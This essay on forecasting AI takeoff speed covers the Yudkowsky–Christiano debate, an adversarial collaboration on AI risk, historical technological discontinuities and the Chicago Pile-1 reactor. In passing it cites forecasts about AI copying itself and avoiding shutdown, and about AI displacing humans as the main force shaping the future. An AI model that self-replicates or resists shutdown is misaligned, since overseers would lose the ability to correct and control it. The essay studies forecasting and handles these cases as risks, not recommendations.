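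Cotra then observed that Yudkowsky had argued for better algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later innovation in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuitry during that time. This concession is significant because if the important algorithms came early, in small animals, and a long period of growth followed, evolution looks more like Christiano's account of technology, in which the big ideas arrive while the product is still bad.

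How far the human case should move somebody also depends on how plausible they find Christiano's explanation of it. If they give that explanation a probability of 50 per cent, his bound lets their probability for the rival view rise from 20 per cent to at most 33 per cent. If they give it only 10 per cent, the rival view could rise to 71 per cent. In a discussion with Christiano and colleagues a week earlier, Yudkowsky said that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often don't deserve a high prior probability. Two people who give the rival view the same initial probability can therefore reach very different conclusions from the same fact, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

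Studying the evidence in more detail does not reliably lead researchers to agree either. In a separate conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling until he studied it. He then decided that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the leap in human abilities, and that AI training would contain nothing similar. Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages humans lacked, since nobody can join human brains into a larger one. He added that complicated histories tend to contain thresholds, so people should expect some in the history of AI too. Ngo expected people to smooth these out by doing whatever AI could not yet do, whereas early humans had no other intelligent species to fill such gaps.

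### How much trust a theory earns

Christiano said that trend extrapolation had worked extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting. To judge a prediction's likely accuracy, he would first check whether it extrapolated a trend, and how far. Yudkowsky regarded graphs as surface phenomena, less stable than their underlying causes. His example was Moravec, who forecast computing power successfully but, in Yudkowsky's view, got AI wrong.

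Yudkowsky and Christiano looked up Moravec's 1988 book during their conversation. Moravec had predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the computing power of a human mind before 2010, but that a $1,000 home computer would not do so until about 2030. Yudkowsky had remembered the earlier date and so considered the forecast a failure. Christiano thought Moravec had meant something closer to the later date, which could make him one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. Yudkowsky thought this showed how easily people reinterpret old forecasts once they know what happened. He expected that if anyone survived a sudden takeoff, someone would fit a curve through it afterwards and say it had been on trend.

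The worry that people can fit trends to events afterwards is reasonable, but it applies just as much to theories. Christiano found it strange that Yudkowsky claimed to know a deep truth about AGI that would surprise trend-followers, but no similar truths about anything else. Ngo had also asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions, without much success.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave forecasters a general reason to distrust big theories. For about twenty years he collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Using Isaiah Berlin's terms, he divided the experts into hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. The hedgehogs predicted substantially worse on average, and even the foxes struggled to beat simple extrapolation. Yudkowsky looks much more like a hedgehog. But Tetlock's result is an average over political theories, most of which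 had never passed a serious test, and physicists also rely on a few big ideas. The result is still a good reason to be less confident in Yudkowsky's theory, though we can't tell from it how much less.

Yudkowsky had answered this kind of criticism in 2017, when he wrote against what he calls blind empiricism. He accepted Tetlock's finding and the research on planning. In one 2002 experiment, people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. But he thought many people had wrongly concluded from such results that it was unsafe to have a theory at all.

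Yudkowsky described asking to see the code for some AI experiments before he heard the results, so that he could test his own predictions. A supporter of MIRI objected, and Yudkowsky suspected the supporter thought he was offering predictions as a substitute for experiments. In another example, a founder rushed to show users an early product and was disheartened when they rejected it. Yudkowsky thought the founder had learned very little, because the product was not yet the best tool for any task and nobody should have expected users to switch. He wanted people to build a causal model, use it to make predictions in advance and drop it quickly if it failed. He recommended the outside view for cases that closely resemble each other, such as Christmas shopping from one year to the next, and causal models for cases where the mechanisms differ.

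This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all theories. It also sets a standard that Yudkowsky struggled to meet in 2021, when Christiano asked him for predictions on any subject he liked.

### Which mistake is worse

Yudkowsky most fears being one more person surprised by the future. He argued that someone who reasoned like Christiano one or five million years ago would have dismissed the idea that brains could ever outpace evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, that person would have noted that hominids could eat only as much food as their surroundings offered, and that their hand axes were nothing compared with a wasp's sting. Christiano disagreed, saying that human culture had by then been speeding up for tens of thousands of years, and that anyone who followed that trend would have expected something enormous on a similar timescale.

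Christiano worries more about crediting a theory with every surprise when it predicted none of them. He said that if he and Yudkowsky would give the same forecasts for everything before the end, neither could claim a better record. He is right, so AlphaGo cannot count as a success for Yudkowsky's method, because professional-quality forecasts had given it a 20 per cent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol and Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them at the time.

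The two mistakes would also have different consequences. People may waste years preparing for a sudden takeoff that doesn't happen, but if they wrongly expect a gradual one, they may have no time to prepare. This is a good reason to plan for a sudden takeoff even if it is unlikely, but it doesn't make one more likely. Forecasters who raise the probability because being unprepared would be dangerous count that danger twice, once in the forecast and again when deciding how much to prepare.

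### What a smooth year is worth

Bayes' rule shows why ordinary progress does so little to settle the dispute. The odds between two views after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the views gave to it. Suppose the gradual view gives another year of smooth progress a probability of 0.95, and the threshold view, which expects a break at some unknown time, gives it 0.80. For somebody who starts at even odds, a smooth year raises the probability of the gradual view to

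0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

A person who began at 80 per cent would move to about 83, and one who began at 20 per cent would move to about 23. They would still be about 60 points apart, though both had reasoned correctly.

An observation has a much larger effect when the views differ more on how likely it is. Yudkowsky, for example, said that $10 trillion of spending on AGI projects would be perhaps 20 times as likely in Christiano's world as in his own. The probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02 in the table only illustrate that ratio.

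| Observation | Probability on the gradual view | Probability on the threshold view | Gradual view, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stays smooth for a year | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Progress breaks sharply above trend | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Spending reaches $10 trillion | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% |

If the years were independent, about 17 smooth ones would provide as much evidence as that level of spending. A single sharp break would cancel about eight smooth years. Someone who holds the threshold view can therefore see several smooth years without changing their mind much, and can also reasonably treat one break as important.

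The calculation requires each side to state its own probabilities, but Yudkowsky and Christiano often stated each other's instead. Yudkowsky repeatedly said that AlphaGo should have surprised Christiano, who said it had not. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. He admitted he did not know how many frames its predecessor MuZero would have needed, so he couldn't yet tell how large the improvement was.

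### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano offered to bet on revenue from coding models, test scores, robotics, wages, industry sizes, or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky said he knew little about the period before the end. If Christiano predicted that Moore's law would continue for three years, Yudkowsky would predict the same. For most short-term questions, both men would start with the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, and reach similar numbers.

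Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but could not say which. He said that in 2015 he could not have picked out Go as one of them, so he would have needed to bet on a portfolio of trends. Christiano was willing to make such a bet if somebody found a way to count the breaks.

Such a bet could have been informative. Suppose it covered 20 independent trends, each with a 5 per cent chance of breaking on the gradual view and a 20 per cent chance on the threshold view. The gradual view then predicts one break on average, and the threshold view four. Exactly one break would favour the gradual view by about 6.5 to 1, and exactly four would favour the threshold view by about 16 to 1. AI trends are not independent, because one new method can move many of them together, so the true ratios would be smaller.

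Yudkowsky and Christiano considered other ways to test their disagreement, but each had a defect. A factory that could build a complete copy of itself would have supported Christiano's view, but its absence would not have supported Yudkowsky's. Neither expected an AI to pass a rigorous Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, until very late, so an early pass would have counted against both. Yudkowsky predicted that GPT-5 would need a large change in design before it really understood what was going on, whereas Christiano expected bigger models with small adjustments to be enough. But when Christiano listed possible changes and asked which were large, the answers implied that researchers were already making more than one large change a year. Yudkowsky said that most large changes bring only small improvements, so they still had no clear test.

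Nobody can collect on a bet about the end of the world. The two men settled for the idea of discussing what they expected over the next three years and having somebody compare the results afterwards. Later that autumn they found one question to bet on, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### An adversarial collaboration

Christiano and Yudkowsky are only two people, and they might have failed to persuade each other for personal reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a larger group after its 2022 forecasting tournament revealed large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues report what happened when people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

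The study's participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, debated online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments had not caused even these changes. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by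 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the forecasters expected that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. As in the Bayesian example, the difficulty is that people who disagree enormously about 2100 may expect nearly the same things by 2030.

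The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust. The distrust has some basis, because five independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely have only a 33 per cent chance of all being true. But a reader pointed out that the concerned group's summary of its own position opened with the claim that human survival requires many things to go right. Each side can therefore see the other's forecast as depending on a long chain of steps.

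Another reader suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because it was predicting something unprecedented, and so had to explain why the future would differ from the past. A third accepted this explanation but did not think it justified relying on theory, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

The study was small, and because nearly all the sceptics were generalists while all the concerned participants were specialists, it cannot separate the effect of people's opinions from that of their training. It also concerned catastrophe, which involves much more than the speed of takeoff. Both groups considered it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If people are waiting for their colleagues to change their minds first, even good evidence may take a long time to shift a group's opinion.

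## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and the 5 per cent base rate in the 2021 discussion was only a guess. In 2015, AI Impacts began looking for past technologies that had jumped ahead of trend, partly so that AI forecasters could start from a count instead. Its researchers found many jumps, but the rate depends heavily on the denominator used.

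### How the researchers found and measured jumps

According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts began its search for sudden technological jumps with about 90 suggestions. It gathered them by asking people on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. It then looked for something measurable related to each suggestion. For a hypothetical report that fishing hooks suddenly became stronger in 1997, it might have looked for records of hook strength, spending on hooks, or how many fish one hook could catch. When it published, AI Impacts had not finished investigating about 50 of the suggestions, often because it could find no data.

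Researchers measured how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new data point was. For example, a machine that took a technology from 600 units to 800 in five years, on a trend of two units a year, made 100 years of progress in five and so was 95 years ahead. Because they subtracted the time that had passed, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

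This calculation assumes a straight line. Suppose instead that progress had been exponential, at a third of a per cent a year, which is also two units a year at a level of 600. Going from 600 to 800 would then take

ln(800/600) / ln(1 + 1/300) ≈ 86 years,

and the machine would be 81 years ahead. The two answers are close because the gain is modest. A machine that scored 6,000 would be about 2,700 years ahead on the straight line but only about 690 on the exponential.

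The researchers used one of these two shapes unless the data very clearly followed another. One researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, since a new point far from the best-fitting line isn't surprising when the earlier data are sparse or noisy.

### The ten largest clear cases

The investigation covered 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, with 88 in all. Of these, 39 were large (a hundred years or more), 20 were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can cause discontinuities in several related trends.

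| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
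| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon or passenger across the Atlantic | 351 (weapon) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Maximum superconducting temperature | 140 |

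Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, expected that more careful work might change this list by one or two events, and said she would be surprised by a change of more than three. She also looked for causes, and some of the events seem to have happened because somebody wanted an extreme object, rather than because engineers had suddenly become much more capable. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, since it was only accurate enough to hit a city.

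Several of these records had little practical value at first, much as Christiano said of the first aeroplane. The first telegraph cable, for example, worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Nuclear weapons, the largest physical case, are an exception.

### Aeroplanes, chess programs and AlexNet

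The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a real jump. Ocean liners had been getting a little faster for about 80 years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually too. The Wright brothers' *Flyer* had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace estimates that if the *Flyer* could have crossed the ocean at that speed in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But no aeroplane could set a transatlantic speed record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, so the first nonstop crossing raised the record sharply.

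Missiles had to pass a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots to make even the shortest Atlantic crossing. In 1945, a Lockheed Constellation aeroplane had crossed at 288 knots. Grace points out that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump in crossing speed, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and physics gives the speed needed to cross an ocean. The forecast would have used the trend in rocket speeds to estimate the date and physical theory to show that there would be a jump.

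The two AI trends in the collection contain no jump of more than ten years. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by having them play each other on standard hardware, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers its ratings from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rise steadily through 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Steady progress has to pass the human level at some moment, so the victory that the public saw as a turning point did not require a jump. The largest jump was four years, in 2008, when the association started testing a much stronger program and faster computers at about the same time.

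AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4 per cent of them, while every other team in the contest's first three years mislabelled at least 25 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend extrapolated from the error rate itself, four years ahead using the logarithm of the error rate and six years ahead using its reciprocal. There are only two years of earlier results, too few to show which extrapolation is right.

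AlexNet also shows a weakness of measuring jumps in years. Where progress has been slow, a modest gain can put a technology millennia ahead of trend. The tallest structures took about 7,000 years to go from 5 metres to 13, so the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser was bound to be far ahead. Where progress is fast, even an enormous gain may amount to only a few years of progress. Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of one hour and horizons double every four months. A three-year jump would raise the system's horizon to 512 hours, about three months of full-time work, and AI Impacts would not count it. A ten-year jump would require a roughly billionfold increase, so the absence of such jumps in AI is not very reassuring.

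### When the curve decides the answer

The number of jumps can also depend on which curve researchers choose. *Historic trends in ship size*, by AI Impacts, examined the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876, fitting a straight line until about 1800 and an exponential afterwards. It found 11 jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and six in displacement, the ship's weight. The largest was 77 years, for HMS *Warrior* in 1860, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls.

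A hyperbola removes all of these jumps. The researchers noticed that 1/tonnage³ fell in roughly a straight line that would reach zero in about 1869. If *t* is the year and *k* a constant, this means

tonnage = [*k*(1869 − *t*)]^(−1/3).

On this curve, tonnage doubles each time the years remaining until 1869 fall to an eighth of what they were. Starting in 1821, with 48 years left, the first doubling takes 42 years and the second takes about five. The curve reaches infinite tonnage in 1869, so no ship can be further ahead of it than the number of years left until then. This is why the *Great Eastern*'s lead in tonnage falls from about 400 years to 11, the most possible in 1858.

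A hyperbola fitted past growth in ship size well and then failed completely. Nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. The simple equations for recursive self-improvement also give hyperbolas, so someone who fitted one to AI progress could correctly describe the arrival of superintelligence as on trend.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere also got widely varying estimates for the fastest journeys around the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, he puts the first flight around the world, which he dates to 1931, 11 years ahead of trend by one estimate and 40.5 by another. One of his models put the first cosmonaut's journey only a year ahead, but the same model would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

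### Dividing by what?

A forecaster who accepts the ten events still has to turn them into a rate. AI Impacts gives several rates, which lead to very different forecasts. The last column of the table shows what each yearly rate, and the rate per data point, implies for a single trend over 20 years.

| What one divides by | Large robust jumps | Chance of one in 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years, averaged across trends | 0.001 per trend per year | 2% |
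| Years, with all trends pooled | About 0.0002 per year | 0.4% |
| New data points | 1.4% of points | 25%, with one point a year |
| Trends | 32% of trends | Depends on the length of the trend |
| Total progress | 14% of progress | Depends on how much progress occurs |

The pooled rate is so low because a few trends include thousands of years of ancient history with very little data. The rate per data point can overstate the chance of a jump, because it depends on how often progress is recorded. If somebody recorded a new point every month instead of every year, the same 1.4 per cent would imply a 97 per cent chance of a jump in 20 years, although recording progress more often doesn't make it less smooth.

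Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained a large robust jump somewhere in the period examined, which could be a few decades or several millennia. This count includes some events more than once. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, appears in three overlapping trends for the height of structures. When areas are counted instead of trends, nine of the 21 (43 per cent) had such a jump.

The share of progress is probably the most useful of these numbers for the dispute about takeoff. It doesn't depend on dates or on how often anyone took measurements, and it can be used to estimate the chance that AI will pass a particular level of ability during a jump, which is close to the question in dispute. If human-level ability is like a randomly chosen point on an average trend, that chance is 14 per cent. This is a big assumption, because the theory-first argument is that human-level ability is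 a special point.

All of these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends, or 5 per cent, contain a large robust jump. People suggest half of those 50 to the researchers and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the other 950. The researchers then examine about 72 trends, of which 25, or roughly a third, contain a jump. A result of 32 per cent is therefore compatible with a true rate of 5 per cent.

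AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound, though the researchers examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team had found many where it wasn't looking for them, but she still thought they were not very common.

### A less selective sample

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. They included aviation, candles, condoms, film and radar. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity in their history, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the sample.

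This is a better way to choose cases, but the judgments about them are much rougher. In *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, Sempere (2020) rarely bases these judgments on a measured trend. He counts aviation as a jump because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers. He counts petroleum because people had used it since ancient times and its use took off in about 1850, which sounds more like a change in the rate of growth than a jump in level. Wikipedia's list may also favour technologies with eventful histories, because people write about those.

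AI Impacts had already examined eight of the same technologies. Sempere thought seven of these plausibly had big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three of the eight, all large and robust. He assumed about a third of his 12 big cases would pass AI Impacts' test. That leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to 10 per cent.

Sempere also estimated that, leaving out printing, technologies took an average of 88 years to have their first big discontinuity, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. He therefore put the rate at about 1 per cent a year for a technology that jumps at some point. Multiplying this by his 10 per cent gives 0.1 per cent a year for any technology, the same as AI Impacts' average across trends. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Sempere's number depends on his guess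 of a third, and AI Impacts' number includes much older history and comes from trends chosen for their jumps.

Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30 per cent chance of a large robust discontinuity, with perhaps a 2 per cent chance each year if there is to be one. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment and expected to change it if he thought about it more. His forecast for AI therefore comes mostly from his judgement about AI rather than from the 50 technologies.

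### Which of these technologies AI resembles

The discontinuities in AI Impacts' collection are very unevenly distributed. Sixteen of the trends measure what it calls product features, which are good qualities other than the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends contain 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Another six measure roughly what a product is for, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day with a cotton gin. They contain only two discontinuities, neither of them large.

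Christiano would predict this, since competition should smooth progress in the performance that customers pay for, while neglected qualities could still jump. The count supports him if AI ability is like cotton cleaning in being something customers pay for. But six trends is a small sample. Even if 30 per cent of such trends contained a large jump, a sample of six would contain none about 12 per cent of the time. Grace lists the effect of directed effort on jumps as a question still to be studied.

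Other patterns are less favourable to gradualists. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace made this comparison quickly and thinks somebody should check it. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old rate from a higher level. Four of the ten large robust events also come from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a technology could not affect the record until it could make the whole crossing.

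AI research may have a threshold of this kind. An AI agent can write code much faster than a person, but its speed is of limited use on a project that it can't finish without help. If agents became reliable enough to complete such projects alone, several years of improvement in speed could affect the pace of research at once. But people can divide a research project into parts and give an agent the parts it can do, which would make the change more gradual. Unlike an aeroplane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic, an agent that can do half of a project may still save a researcher a lot of time.

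A forecaster who thinks AI is like the cotton gin should start with a low probability of a large jump, and one who thinks it is like transatlantic flight should start with a much higher one. In the second case, it also helps to track AI's reliability separately from its speed, as someone could have tracked the range of aeroplanes before the first transatlantic flight in 1919. However, the distance across the Atlantic was known, whereas nobody has yet measured how reliable an AI must be to do research alone.

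## The nuclear chain reaction as a precedent

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor also had to find a threshold that nobody had crossed, but they could measure how close they were. Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction since at least 2006, because a tiny change in a pile of uranium can make the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that grows exponentially. The case supports theory-first forecasting, since a theorist foresaw a break that no trend showed. But physicists needed nine years and many experiments to find out where the break was.

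### From moonshine to fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he thought nuclear energy came out only in small amounts. This was reasonable given the experiments of the time. Physicists fired particles at atoms, nearly all the particles missed, and the few hits released far less energy than the whole experiment consumed.

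Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, thought of a way round this in the same month. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the idea came to him as he was crossing a London street. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of these could break up another nucleus, and nobody would have to keep supplying particles. Theory now showed that such a reaction would grow exponentially if some element released enough neutrons, but nobody knew whether any element did.

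Szilard first tried beryllium. The physicist Edward Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Szilard thought one of beryllium's five neutrons was already almost free. The experiment failed. Szilard was right about the mechanism but had chosen the wrong material, and five years after his idea he still had no chain reaction.

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium. Physicists soon calculated that each split, or fission, released a great deal of energy, but they did not know whether it also released neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, took his worry about a chain reaction to Isidor Rabi, who passed it on to Enrico Fermi. Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

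Both Fermi and Szilard wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, whereas Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent was not foolish, given that he did not know how many neutrons fission released, but Szilard's precautions would have made sense even if the chance was only 10 per cent.

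Two separate teams at Columbia University, Szilard with Walter Zinn and Fermi with Herbert Anderson, then set out to measure how many neutrons each fission released. Fermi later said that a small difference in the number might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. The teams found that each fission released somewhat more than two neutrons on average. That was enough in principle, but some neutrons escape from the pile and atoms that do not split absorb others. The physicists still had to find an arrangement of materials that lost few enough neutrons to sustain the reaction.

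### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If a pile begins with *N* neutrons and gets no others from outside, then after *n* generations it has

*N* · *k*^*n*.

Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons in a pile with *k* = 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold, while in a pile with *k* = 0.999 it falls to about 0.005 per cent of its starting value. The two piles differ by 0.2 per cent in *k*, but if they start with the same number of neutrons, the first ends with almost 500 million times as many as the second.

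Yudkowsky used this arithmetic in 2021 to answer Christiano's claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said that simple models of feedback do not work this way, because they behave very differently at a factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. He agreed that an almost critical pile had existed before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier".

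This is only half of the arithmetic, because a pile below the threshold is not inert. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, so a real pile always has a steady source. If the source adds *S* neutrons in each generation, the total settles at

*S* · (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S* / (1 − *k*).

The pile multiplies its source by 10 when *k* is 0.9, by 100 when *k* is 0.99 and by 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. For this reason, *Homogeneous Nuclear Chain Reactions*, a text on reactor theory, counts even a small piece of ordinary uranium as a chain-reacting system, though a very inefficient one. Output rises predictably as *k* approaches the threshold, so someone who measures it can estimate how far away the threshold is.

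### Finding the threshold in Chicago

Fermi's group moved to the University of Chicago in 1942 and built its reactor in a squash court under the stands of a sports ground. The reactor was a pile of graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium or uranium oxide. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium.

The team had first tested small piles of each arrangement. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* gives a *k* of 1.07 for the arrangement with uranium metal and 1.04 and 1.03 for the two main ones with oxide. These values are for a pile of infinite size. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, so its *k* is lower, but the loss matters less as the pile grows. The team could therefore expect a large enough pile to reach a *k* of 1, though these tests gave only a rough idea of how large.

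To find the critical size more precisely, they measured the pile as they built it. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and each morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The foil's radioactivity, *A*, goes towards infinity as the pile approaches criticality, so a graph of *A* is hard to extrapolate. Fermi plotted *R*²/*A* instead, where *R* is the effective radius of the pile. In theory, if the materials had a *k* of exactly 1 at infinite size, *A* would grow in proportion to *R*², and *R*²/*A* would stay constant. With better materials, *R*²/*A* falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

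The table shows six of the measurements listed in Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*. The last column, calculated from his numbers, gives the layer at which a straight line through each row and the row above it would reach zero.

| Layers built | Intensity *A* | *R*²/*A* | Critical layer predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
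| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th. Even at layer 25, a straight-line extrapolation would have come within about eight layers of the right answer. The early predictions also put the critical point too low, which is the safer error when trying to avoid going critical by accident.

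Fermi used theory to choose which quantity to plot, then extrapolated it to find the threshold. A forecaster who knew no nuclear physics would have done much worse with the same data. Between layers 15 and 36 the intensity rose about 11-fold, which looks like exponential growth of some 12 per cent a layer. Continuing that growth gives an intensity of 3,700 at layer 54, less than a third of the true value, and 5,300 at layer 57, where the real pile could sustain a growing reaction.

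The earlier tests alone would not have been enough to predict the pile's critical size accurately. The pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team had built it inside a tent of balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if the pile fell short of criticality. Fermi concluded that the tests had underestimated *k* by only about 0.003 or 0.004. Near a threshold, an error this small can greatly change the predicted size.

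By the afternoon of 1 December 1942, Zinn and Anderson were certain that the pile would sustain a reaction once they withdrew the control rods. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* recounts that they locked the rods and waited for Fermi. The next day, Fermi had the last rod pulled out step by step. Before the final step, he announced that the intensity would climb without leveling off, which it did.

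Yudkowsky's "one hour earlier" fairly describes the final step but leaves out the earlier warning. The intensity had already risen almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, and the team knew what the rise meant.

The pile also went critical much less violently than one might expect from *k* alone. Fermi stopped the first run at about half a watt. With every control strip out, *k* was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. A doubling at that *k* takes about 1,150 generations, so if each generation had lasted a thousandth of a second, the intensity would have doubled in little more than a second. The pile was slower because a small percentage of the neutrons from fission come out after a delay, and at 1.0006 the reaction could not grow without them.

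The delay disappears if *k* rises far enough above 1 for the prompt neutrons to sustain the reaction by themselves, and the reaction then runs away. Yudkowsky and Soares put this margin at about 0.65 per cent in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. *k* determines whether a reaction grows, but the speed also depends on how long a generation lasts, which the physicists had to learn from experiments.

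### The bomb and its price

Nuclear weapons also produced one of the largest discontinuities in AI Impacts' collection, but this jump has little to do with the threshold at *k* = 1. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) treats the two separately and warns against inferring from the jump in weapons that AI is especially likely to develop abruptly. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945, the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times. Ordinary explosives also rely on chain reactions. The jump happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between.

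Grace argues that the power of bombs would have jumped even if critical mass had not ruled out small, weak nuclear bombs. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if the power of bombs had grown steadily over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive energy per weight. Fitting a straight line, or an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder, still puts them more than 3,000 years ahead.

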